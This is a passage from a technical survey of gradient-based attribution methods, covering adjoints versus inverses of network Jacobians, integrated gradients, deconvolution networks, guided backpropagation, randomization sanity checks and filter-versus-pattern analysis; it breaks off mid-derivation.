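The transpose Jᵀ and the pseudoinverse J⁺ are equal only if every nonzero singular value of J is 1, as Shu (2026) notes in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*. If the nonzero singular values all equal some other number c, then Jᵀ is c² times J⁺, and the images they produce differ only in overall brightness.

Suppose J has singular values 10 and 0.1, and the input change x contains both patterns with strength 1. Their strengths in the output are 10 and 0.1. The pseudoinverse divides by the singular values and returns 1 and 1. The adjoint multiplies by them a second time and returns 100 and 0.01. JᵀJx therefore weights the first pattern 10,000 times as heavily as the second, although the two were equally strong in the input.

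The same condition applies to the backward pass through a whole network. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (Boughammoura, 2026) considers a linear network with layers of equal width and feeds the network's output into the backward pass. The pass reproduces the forward activations for every input only if each weight matrix after the first layer is orthogonal, which means all its singular values are 1.

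Trained networks are far from this. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 pieces of text. This language model has 32 layers, each of which takes in and returns 4,096 numbers per token. The paper used each Jacobian to calculate the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Since an adjoint image involves JᵀJ, the ratio of its largest weight to its smallest is the square of the condition number.

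| Layers of Llama 3.1 8B | Condition number of J | Ratio of weights in JᵀJ |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | about 10⁶ | about 10¹² |
| 5–19 | 10² to 10³ | 10⁴ to 10⁶ |
| 20–31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ to 10¹² |

A single very small singular value can make the condition number huge, even if most of the others are similar. Effective rank avoids this problem. It is defined as exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² is each pattern's share of the total, and it equals k when k patterns have equal shares. For the product of all 32 layers, Fernando and Guitchounts found an effective rank of 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. For Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers, it was 5.9. In OLMo 3 7B it was about 326 before training and about 42 after, so training caused much of the concentration in that model.

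The shares pᵢ are also the relative weights in JᵀJ, so an adjoint image carried back through all the layers would consist mostly of the same few patterns for almost any input change. However, Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token through a layer as if it were the only token in the text, so their Jacobians leave out the influence of one token on another. Even when the effective rank is low, the other patterns may be weak rather than in the null space. An inverse could then restore them, but it would also greatly amplify error.

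Averaging Jacobians over many inputs can hide how each one's adjoint relates to its inverse. The matrices [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, −1]] both have singular values of 1, so the adjoint of each is its inverse. Their average is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which has no inverse. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found that the singular values of averaged Jacobians differed visibly from those of individual ones in four language models. The paper analyses the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that uses an averaged Jacobian to read words from a model's internal state. The lens assigns each word w the direction Jᵀw = Σσᵢ⟨uᵢ, w⟩vᵢ. This applies the adjoint, so patterns with large singular values count for more. The pseudoinverse would divide by σᵢ instead, giving more weight to the patterns to which the output responds least.

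### Why inversion leaves a single-score map unchanged

This unevenness disappears when the map starts from a single score, because the pseudoinverse then only rescales the gradient. To prove this, let g be the score's gradient, so that J = gᵀ, and find the smallest input change v that changes the score by s to first order. Write v = αg + n, where n is perpendicular to g. The score changes by gᵀv = α‖g‖², so α must be s/‖g‖². With α fixed, the squared length of v, α²‖g‖² + ‖n‖², is smallest when n = 0, so v = sg/‖g‖².

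The result looks identical to the saliency map once the display is scaled to its brightest pixel. The row gᵀ has only one nonzero singular value, ‖g‖, so there are no relative weights to correct. Damping only changes the multiplier to s/(‖g‖² + λ).

This result limits the comparison with seismic imaging more than any other. A seismic survey records many values, and least-squares migration improves the image by fitting it to all of them at once. A single class score provides only one value to fit, and the pseudoinverse sets the change in every direction perpendicular to g to zero.

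Inverting several outputs together can give a different result from backpropagating from one of them, because the inverse also fixes how the other outputs change. Suppose that, over two pixels, the "dog" score has gradient (1, 1) and the "cat" score has gradient (0, 1). Backpropagating from "dog" gives (1, 1). Inverting both scores to raise "dog" by 1 and leave "cat" unchanged gives (1, 0), because brightening the second pixel would also raise "cat".

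In general, if no gradient is a combination of the others, the pseudoinverse takes the part of the "dog" gradient perpendicular to all the others and divides it by that part's squared length. The picture then depends on which other outputs the user includes, and it can become unstable. If the second score were for a similar breed of dog, with gradient (1, 1.1), the inverse would give (11, −10), and a slight change in either gradient would change these numbers a lot.

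### Why a gradient depends on the metric

Even for a single score, a gradient map depends on the metric used to measure the size of input changes. A small change v alters the score by gᵀv under any metric, but the map shows the input direction in which the score rises fastest for a change of a given size. If the squared size of v is vᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero change a positive size, that direction is M⁻¹g. Ordinary backpropagation corresponds to M = I.

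*AdjointBackMap* (Wan and Choe, 2021) discusses the choice of inner product for image classifiers. Strictly speaking, backpropagated numbers belong to the dual space, whose members are linear measurements of images rather than images. An inner product lets us display a measurement as a picture, and Wan and Choe use the standard one.

Changing the units of an input can change which input has the largest gradient. Suppose a score rises by 2 for each metre of a person's height and by 0.05 for each kilogram of weight. The gradient for height is 40 times as large. If we measure height in centimetres, its gradient falls to 0.02 and weight has the larger one, although the model is the same. We could instead measure changes in standard deviations. If these are 0.1 metres and 15 kilograms, a change of one standard deviation moves the score by 0.2 for height and 0.75 for weight, whichever units we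 use.

Images also require a choice of metric, though this is less obvious because all pixels have the same unit. Under the ordinary metric, random speckle and a smooth change in lighting are equally large if their squared pixel changes have the same sum, but smooth changes account for much more of the variation among real photographs.

### The covariance-weighted inverse

Knowledge of how inputs vary can also go into the inversion. Let x be the input measured from its average, with covariance matrix C. We observe y = Jx + e, where the error e has covariance N and is uncorrelated with x. We want the matrix K for which Ky is closest to x, in mean squared error. With the best K, the remaining error x − Ky is uncorrelated with y, since otherwise we could use the correlation to improve the estimate. Writing E for the average, this means that E[xyᵀ] = K E[yyᵀ]. Substituting y = Jx + e turns E[xyᵀ]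 into CJᵀ and E[yyᵀ] into JCJᵀ + N, so

K = CJᵀ(JCJᵀ + N)⁻¹.

Geophysicists know this formula from Albert Tarantola's Bayesian inversion theory, in which C describes what they expect of the ground before the survey and N describes the errors in the data. If the expectations and errors are both Gaussian, the most probable x minimizes (y − Jx)ᵀN⁻¹(y − Jx) + xᵀC⁻¹x. Setting this expression's gradient to zero gives x = (JᵀN⁻¹J + C⁻¹)⁻¹JᵀN⁻¹y. This equals Ky, because (JᵀN⁻¹J + C⁻¹)CJᵀ and JᵀN⁻¹(JCJᵀ + N) both expand to JᵀN⁻¹JCJᵀ + Jᵀ.

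Setting C = I and N = λI gives the damped inverse. If λ is very large, K is close to Jᵀ/λ. So when inputs have no known structure and errors are much larger than the signal, a scaled adjoint is nearly the best linear estimate. This supports Claerbout's point that adjoints tolerate poor data.

Shu arrives at the same K by changing the metric. If A is the metric for inputs and B the metric for outputs, the adjoint of J is A⁻¹JᵀB. Setting A = C⁻¹ and B = (JCJᵀ + N)⁻¹ measures changes in each space relative to the usual variation there. The adjoint is then CJᵀ(JCJᵀ + N)⁻¹, which is K. Shu calls this the natural adjoint.

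An adjoint can therefore also be the best linear inverse, given the right metrics. But computing B still requires inverting a matrix that contains J. The covariances also differ between layers and the Jacobian differs between inputs, and Shu considers it impractical to estimate the metrics each time. Shu's method instead learns, from sample inputs, a linear correction that turns backpropagated signals into estimates of activations.

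For a single score, K is Cg/(gᵀCg + N), so the saliency map is proportional to Cg instead of g. Unlike the earlier inversions, this one changes the map. Haufe and colleagues' suppressor example shows how large the change can be. In it, X₁ = Y − X₂, and the best prediction of Y has gradient (1, 1) although X₂ is only a nuisance. If Y and X₂ both have variance 1, then C = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] and Cg = (1, 0), which gives X₂ no weight. For linear models, g is called the filter and Cg the pattern.

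The improvement comes from C, which describes the data and not the network. Each entry of Cg is the covariance between one input and the output of the linear model, so an input that the model ignores can have a large entry if it covaries with one that the model uses. Cg is therefore evidence of the inputs' association with the model's output, rather than of the output's sensitivity to them. It is evidence of association with the target only to the extent that the model predicts the target well.

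In a nonlinear network, g varies from input to input. Stein's identity extends the result to the average gradient if the inputs are Gaussian. The average Jacobian then equals the slope of the best linear fit from inputs to outputs, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains. Multiplying the average gradient by C therefore still gives the covariance of each input with the output. The further the inputs are from Gaussian, the larger the error can be. Ostrow and colleagues reject the Gaussian argument for transformers because a few of their internal activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

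### Contribution scores and the impossibility theorem

Contribution claims don't require an inverse, because they divide up an output instead of recovering an input. The simplest method, gradient times input, is exact for ReLU networks without biases (the constants that layers usually add to their weighted sums). In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k, so f(kx) = kf(x). Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives Σxᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x), so the scores add up to the output.

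Wan and Choe use this identity to reproduce the value of any unit in a bias-free image classifier from the input and an adjoint image. They chose adjoints because inverting such a network is ill-posed. *AdjointBackMapV2* (Wan and Choe, 2021) extends the method to networks with biases by treating every bias as an extra input, and reports almost no error on three classifiers. What they call reconstruction recovers the unit's value, not the image, and in the extended method part of that value comes from biases, which don't correspond to any pixel.

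Integrated gradients handles nonlinear functions more generally. The user picks a baseline x̄, such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from x̄ to x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

By the chain rule, the scores sum to the integral of f's rate of change along the line, which is f(x) − f(x̄). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives this property, called completeness, from the fundamental theorem of line integrals. Integrating along the line also solves the problem of the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. Let f(x) = min(x, 1), with x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise. Software approximates the integral by running backpropagation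 at many points on the line, so the method applies many adjoints and no inverse.

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For f = x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input a score of 0.5. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ changes the output only in the second step, so the scores are 0 and 1. The opposite order gives 1 and 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* cites a theorem that such path methods are the only ones that always satisfy completeness and three other conditions. These conditions are that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores, that an input the function ignores scores zero, and that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that paths other than the straight line keep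 these properties. A claim about an input's contribution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the baseline and the path.

Using such scores as evidence for other claims is also risky. Haufe and colleagues point out that integrated gradients gives credit to suppressor variables, so a high score does not establish an association with the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) contains the best-known result about sensitivity. The result covers every method that is complete and meets the linearity condition on weighted sums, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. For moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

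The one-input functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, every complete method must therefore give the input x = 1 a score of 1 for both functions. But at x = 1, f has slope 1 and g has slope −2, so the score doesn't show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. The plain gradient does, because it is the slope.

The theorem is a worst-case result that rules out a general guarantee that users can infer sensitivity from contribution. It does not show that the scores are uninformative for any particular trained network, and the contribution claim still holds because the scores add up as promised. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that the theorem relies on complicated functions with many linear pieces. It also proves that, even for very simple functions, scores for single inputs can fail when several inputs act as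 a correlated group, while scores for whole groups can succeed.

### Errors of linearization

The gap between adjoint and inverse is separate from the error of treating a nonlinear network as linear, and a network can have either without the other. For example, the network y = (10x₁, 0.1x₂) is linear, so its Jacobian exactly predicts the effect of a change of any size. But its adjoint maps y back to (100x₁, 0.01x₂) instead of (x₁, x₂), which exaggerates x₁ relative to x₂ by a factor of 10,000.

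The adjoint and the inverse of a function's Jacobian can be equal and still give the wrong change in input. The function f(x) = x² has slope 1 at x = 0.5, so both equal 1 there. Both therefore give an increase of 1 in x for an increase of 1 in the output. But raising x by 1 raises the output by 2, and the increase in x needed to raise the output by 1 is about 0.62.

Shu separates the two errors with an identity. Let z = f(x) be the output of a layer and x̂ an estimate of its input x. Then

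z − Jx̂ = (z − Jx) + J(x − x̂).

The last term comes from the error in the estimate. The term z − Jx comes from biases and curvature, and remains even if the estimate is perfect. It vanishes for bias-free ReLU networks, for the same reason that gradient times input is exact there. Driving the whole mismatch to zero would therefore distort x̂ to compensate for a bias, much as least-squares migration adds false reflectors to fit echoes that its model cannot account for.

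The two errors also need different remedies. Integrated gradients accounts for curvature between the baseline and the input, but each gradient it averages is still an adjoint, so it does not undo any mixing of inputs. A linear inversion undoes mixing but is only as accurate as the linear approximation. To recover an input far from the starting point, a program has to recompute J as the estimate changes, just as full-waveform inversion recomputes its wavefields. Geophysicists also have to estimate the speed of waves underground before they can build L, and errors in that estimate carry over into L. Networks have no equivalent source of error at inputs where they are differentiable, because backpropagation applies the exact transpose of J there.

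## Tests of deconvolution networks and guided backpropagation

The maps that ordinary backpropagation makes from photographs often look like noise. Two well-known methods, the deconvolution network and guided backpropagation, alter the backward pass and produce much cleaner maps, in which a viewer can recognize a dog's face or the outline of a bird. The methods' inventors described the process as running the network in reverse.

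### What the inventors claimed

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus proposed the deconvolution network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to probe trained image classifiers. The method starts from one activation in the classifier, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and works back to the pixels. At each layer, it reverses the pooling, sets negative values to zero and applies transposed versions of the layer's filters. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the method uses "switches", which record where each maximum was when the image went through the network, to put the values back in the right place.

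In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a classifier without pooling layers, so it had no switches. Deconvolution networks did not give sharp, recognizable pictures of its higher layers, so the researchers devised guided backpropagation.

| Paper | What the pictures are said to show | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | "what input pattern originally caused a given activation" | Content |
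| Zeiler and Fergus | Image structures "weighted according to their contribution" to the activation | Contribution |
| Zeiler and Fergus | "which parts of the input image are discriminative" | Sensitivity or contribution, for the class |
| Springenberg and colleagues | "the concepts learned by higher network layers" | Content |
| Springenberg and colleagues | The part of the image "most strongly activating this neuron" | Contribution |

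Zeiler and Fergus warn that their reversal of pooling is only an approximate inverse. They expect each picture to resemble a small piece of the original photograph because the switches come from that photograph. For the same reason, Springenberg and colleagues warn that a deconvolution network does not directly visualize learned features. They add that both methods compute an "imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true gradient.

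Two later surveys describe the transpose less carefully, as an inverse. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) says that the deconvolution network inverts the convolutions by using the transpose of the filters, and *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) calls the same step the "inversed computation" of the layers.

### A transpose under the name of an inverse

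In signal processing, deconvolution inverts a convolution. A "deconvolution" layer in a network instead applies the transposed convolution, which is the adjoint. Zeiler and Fergus introduce this step with "to invert this", then explain that in practice it means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

The filter (1, 2, 1) replaces each pixel in a row with twice its own value plus the values of its two neighbours, so a single spike of 1 becomes (1, 2, 1). The transpose applies the flipped filter, which is the same here, and blurs the spike again into (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), this filter's point-spread function. A true inverse would have returned the original spike.

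No method could undo this filter completely, because the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 is in its null space. Away from the ends of the row, the filter turns this pattern into zeros, since −1 + 2 − 1 = 0.

### Why the modified rules are not adjoints either

These pictures would be adjoint images if the methods used only transposed filters, but the methods differ from backpropagation in how they pass a signal back through a ReLU. Let y be the ReLU's input on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass. The plain gradient passes R if y is positive, the deconvolution network passes it if R is positive, and guided backpropagation passes it only if both are.

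| y | R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule of keeping only positive signals cannot be the transpose of any matrix. A transpose maps the sum of two signals to the sum of their results. This rule maps 1 to 1 and −1 to 0, so the results sum to 1, but it maps the sum of the two signals, 0, to 0. Deconvolution networks and guided backpropagation would therefore both fail the dot-product test, whatever forward operator we paired them with.

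For one image and one starting signal, guided backpropagation gives the same answer as a transpose, but of a different network. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, describe the method as ordinary backpropagation with a filter that removes units whose backward signals are negative. These units lower the output, and removing them can give the wrong answer about the original network.

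Consider f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) at the input (1, 1), where the two terms are 2 and 1, so f = 1. Near this input, x₂ cancels and f equals x₁, so the gradient is (1, 0). Deconvolution networks and guided backpropagation both drop the second term, because its backward signal is −1, and return (1, 1). This is wrong as a measure of sensitivity, since a small change in x₂ has no effect on f. It is also wrong as a measure of contribution, since multiplying the gradient by the input gives scores that sum to 1, the value of f, while multiplying (1, 1) by the input gives scores that sum to 2.

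### The image-recovery theorem

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image even in an untrained network with random weights. This is the main evidence against the view that the pictures show what a feature represents, which they could do without being adjoints or inverses.

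Their basic case is a network with one layer of N convolutional filters, a ReLU, and an output layer. All the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation c. A filter w is active on an image patch y, written as a vector, if wᵀy is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters whose output weight V is positive, each multiplied by V.

With many filters, this sum is close to N times the average of one term, and the average is a product of two factors because V and w are independent. The average of the positive part of V is c/√(2π). For the active filters, everything perpendicular to y cancels, because w is as likely to point one way as the other. Along y, only the positive half remains, and it averages c/√(2π). The product is

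(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖,

which is a rescaled copy of the patch. Putting the overlapping patches together gives back the image. The recovery is exact only if all patches have the same size ‖y‖. Otherwise, the division by ‖y‖ strengthens faint patches relative to strong ones.

The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative values of V, which average to zero, so the patch disappears and noise remains. The deconvolution network keeps only positive values of V, but it includes both active and inactive filters, and the average over all filters is also zero. With max-pooling, the deconvolution network behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the largest value in a neighbourhood usually comes from an active filter and so the switches select active filters.

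Small filters also matter, because the number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of weights in each one. Nie and colleagues estimate that 3 by 3 filters on a colour image require at most about a thousand filters for an error below 0.1. They tested these predictions on a photograph of a tabby cat, using networks with random weights. VGG-16 is a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights.

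| Random network | Plain gradient | Deconvolution network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, convolutional | Noise | Noise | Cat |
| The same with max-pooling | Noise | Cat | Cat |
| Three layers, fully connected | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| VGG-16 | Noise | Cat | Cat |

In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every pixel, so recovering the image takes far more units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller photograph, the recovered image was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

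The proof assumes random weights, so it does not cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that training makes the recovery partial. Filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues also loaded trained weights into only the convolutional layers of VGG-16, leaving random weights in the later layers that turn features into class scores. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture as in the fully trained network.

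Nie and colleagues also measured how much the pictures depend on the class. For each of 10,000 photographs, they chose two class scores at random, made a picture from each, and computed the distance between the pictures. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for either modified method. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the pictures from the modified methods hardly changed. These tests are stronger evidence against the modified methods than for the gradient, because two unrelated noise images would also be far apart.

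Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016) among earlier papers that had observed the problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) summarizes Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper as showing that some of these methods lack "neuron discriminativity", meaning that starting from a different neuron makes little difference to the picture.

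### The randomization tests

Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a general test. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

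Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation's pictures did not change as the weights became random, and after training on shuffled labels they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as the reason for the label "bird", although the edge detector draws the same outline.

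The way researchers display a map can affect the result. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation between the old and new maps remained high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored signs, but when they included signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Multiplying the input by random numbers is enough to keep the image visible.

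Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the original code that kept guided backpropagation maps identical after randomization reached the early layers. The correct result therefore covers only the later layers. This agrees with the experiments by Nie and colleagues, in which randomizing only the first convolutional layer made the picture blurry.

Sixt and colleagues also explained why a related group of methods ignores later layers. These methods, which include some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which sends every starting signal in the same direction.

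For example, suppose every layer multiplies its signal by the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Starting signals of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. After one layer they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and after four layers they become (41, 40) and (40, 41), which would look the same if displayed as images. In a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, an LRP map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel".

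The theorem does not cover deconvolution networks or guided backpropagation, because their backward passes are not linear. Sixt and colleagues therefore tested both methods directly. For each of 200 photographs, they replaced the backward signal at a late layer with five random vectors in turn, ran each one back through the network, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity was at least 0.99 for both methods. The plain gradient does not collapse to a single direction like this, because positive and negative weights can cancel.

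### Replies to the randomization tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should respond to changes in the weights, but object to ranking attribution methods by how much their maps change. The usual measure of similarity depends on the covariance between two maps, and unrelated noise maps have a covariance near zero, so a method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would get an excellent score. Plain gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their advantage in these rankings.

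They also argue that an accurate map should keep some of its structure after the upper layers are randomized. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no random layers on top can make the output depend on it. Strong activations tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a random layer, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, the probability that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, so randomizing that layer may leave the class scores largely unchanged.

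Binder and colleagues also tested how much the highlighted areas affect the class score. In each of 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 patches that a method's map scored highest, one after another, and recorded how far the score fell. It fell considerably further for guided backpropagation than for the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This is good evidence that the bright areas in guided backpropagation's maps are important to the network, but not that they are important to one class rather than another. Zheng and colleagues point out that the brightest pixels are the ones that activate many units, so removing them would disrupt almost any decision. Sixt and colleagues also cite a test in which Hooker and colleagues removed high-scoring pixels and retrained the network from scratch. Guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking in that test.

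Another reply is that the results depend on the choice of task. In a typical photograph, most of the edges are on the object, so even a random network can produce a map that outlines it. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), built images with more than one object and trained different networks to identify different ones, such as a digit or a shape. On these tasks, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the original tests to networks that locate objects, and found that explanations of one of them, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

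These passes are compatible with the failures because guided backpropagation depends on early filters, and a network trained to classify digits can learn different early filters from one trained to classify shapes. Comparing two networks can therefore reveal a difference that comparing two class scores within one network does not. The randomization test works best as Binder and colleagues recommend, as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights in the layers a claim is about affect the map at all.

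Researchers still disagree about the cause of the failures. Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the later layers of VGG-16 instead of randomizing them, and the pictures lost much of their content. If the rank-one explanation applied to all these methods, no change to those layers would matter. They also started from only the weakest tenth of the active units in each layer. From the higher layers, the picture was the same as before, which counts against the idea that strong activations are responsible. Their explanation extends the image-recovery theorem to weights that need not be Gaussian, as long as they point equally in all directions. Under this explanation, random weights still average back to the image, but deleting weights disrupts the average.

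### Which claims survive

Zeiler and Fergus had tested their pictures by sliding a grey square over a photograph. When the square covered the structure shown in the picture, the activity of the corresponding feature map fell sharply, and they concluded that the picture showed what stimulated the map. For the three photographs they present, the test supports the claim that the picture shows where the stimulus is. It is much weaker evidence that the picture shows what the stimulus is, because a plain copy of that part of the photograph would have passed too.

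The same experiment undermines the claim that the pictures show the discriminative parts of an image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature responded to text on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the score for the correct class more than covering the text did. In another photograph, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on the dog.

Their content claims have better support where they don't rely on the backward pass alone. For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine images that activated it most strongly. One set of nine seemed to have nothing in common until the backward pass brought out the grass in the background. The set of images is itself evidence about the feature, since different images would have most strongly activated a different feature, and the backward pass helps a viewer notice what they share. Establishing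 that the feature responds to grass, and not to something that accompanies it, would require testing images with and without grass.

The pictures have also helped researchers find faults in early layers. Zeiler and Fergus saw repeating artifacts in the second layer of an existing classifier and traced them to the first layer, which moved its filters four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7, and classification improved. This use fits well with the later evidence that the pictures depend most on early filters.

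Zheng and colleagues propose a more modest reading, in which the pictures show the input information that a network uses, not how important each pixel is. Even the claim that the network uses this information is too strong, because in the earlier example x₂ gets through the first layer and appears in the picture, but then cancels and has no effect on the output. A safer claim is that the pictures show which local structures in a photograph get through the early layers. A clearer picture also doesn't mean that the network is better understood. In Zheng and colleagues' measurements on VGG-16, the pictures resembled the input more closely when the weights were random than after training.

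### Semantic Pullbacks

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026) try to get clean pictures without losing the dependence on class. They start from the fact that many networks, apart from biases, can be written as f(x) = W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) depends on the input. They hold W(x) fixed and apply its transpose to a vector u that selects a class, which gives the pullback, W(x)ᵀu. Because W(x)ᵀ is the true adjoint of W(x), the inner product of the pullback with x equals the class score. Multiplying the pullback by the input element by element therefore gives contributions that sum to that score.

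For a ReLU network, W(x) is the Jacobian and the pullback is the gradient. For smoother units, the pullback and the gradient differ. The SiLU unit, for instance, computes zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a gate between 0 and 1. The pullback multiplies by the gate alone, while the gradient also accounts for how the gate changes with z. At z = −2, the pullback's factor is 0.12 and the gradient's is −0.09. The gradient has the correct sign, because a small increase in z lowers the output.

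Semantic Pullbacks softens these gates on the backward pass. A ReLU with an input of −0.5 is off, so ordinary backpropagation blocks its signal. But if that input varies with a standard deviation of 1 among similar images, the unit is on for about 31% of them, so the softened rule passes 31% of the signal. This is meant to approximate the average pullback over similar images, assuming that the units vary independently. Unlike guided backpropagation, the softened pass is still additive for a given image, so it is the adjoint of a softened network. However, its contributions no longer add up to the original score.

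For networks with attention layers, which mix information from different parts of the image, Satkiewicz and colleagues add a second step. They move the image slightly in the direction of the first pullback and compute a second pullback at the new point. This version is not additive, because that point depends on the chosen class.

They compared the method with others, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and deconvolution, on 1,000 photographs and three classifiers: ResNet-50, VGG11 and the attention-based PVT. They report that on ResNet-50 its infidelity, the error in predicting how large changes to the image affect the score, was several orders of magnitude lower than that of gradients. The maps were also more stable under small changes to the image, and they differed between classes. In a photograph containing objects of four classes, the brightest pixels for each class fell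 on the object of that class.

This improves on guided backpropagation, whose pictures barely depend on the class. But the results mostly concern contribution and location. Satkiewicz and colleagues also make a claim about content, that the method recovers the coherent feature a neuron encodes, and they support it largely by how recognizable the pictures look.

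## Controlled data in which the relevant inputs are known

Nobody knows exactly which pixels in a photograph carry information about the label "dog", so people often judge attribution maps by whether they look sensible. Some researchers instead generate artificial data, building each example from a signal and noise. They then know which input features carry the signal and can check whether a map highlights them.

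### Filter and pattern

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding et al., 2023) describes a disease that a physiological marker would identify perfectly if the marker's normal level did not differ between the sexes. The disease is equally common in both sexes. A model that also receives the patient's sex as input can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that the model relies on sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

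Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal the model must predict and d is an independent distractor. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, and its gradient is (1, −1). As in the earlier example X₁ = Y − X₂, the second input is a suppressor variable.

Suppose s and d both have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance matrix of the inputs is then [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). This vector is the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. Raising s by 1 raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The weights (1, −1) are the filter, which detects the signal.

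Kindermans and colleagues use the same example to point out that the filter has to change whenever the distractor changes direction. If x₂ contained only half of the distractor (x₂ = d/2), the model would have to compute x₁ − 2x₂. The suppressor would then have twice the weight of the informative input, while the pattern would still be (1, 0).

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues gave the general formula in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Suppose a linear model computes several estimates at once, ŝ = Wᵀx, with one filter in each column of W, and all variables have mean 0. We look for the matrix A that best describes how the estimates appear in the inputs, x = Aŝ + ε, where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝᵀ and averaging gives

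E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ].

Since ŝ = Wᵀx, the left side is ΣₓW, where Σₓ is the covariance of the inputs. On the right, E[ŝŝᵀ] is Σₛ, the covariance of the estimates. Therefore

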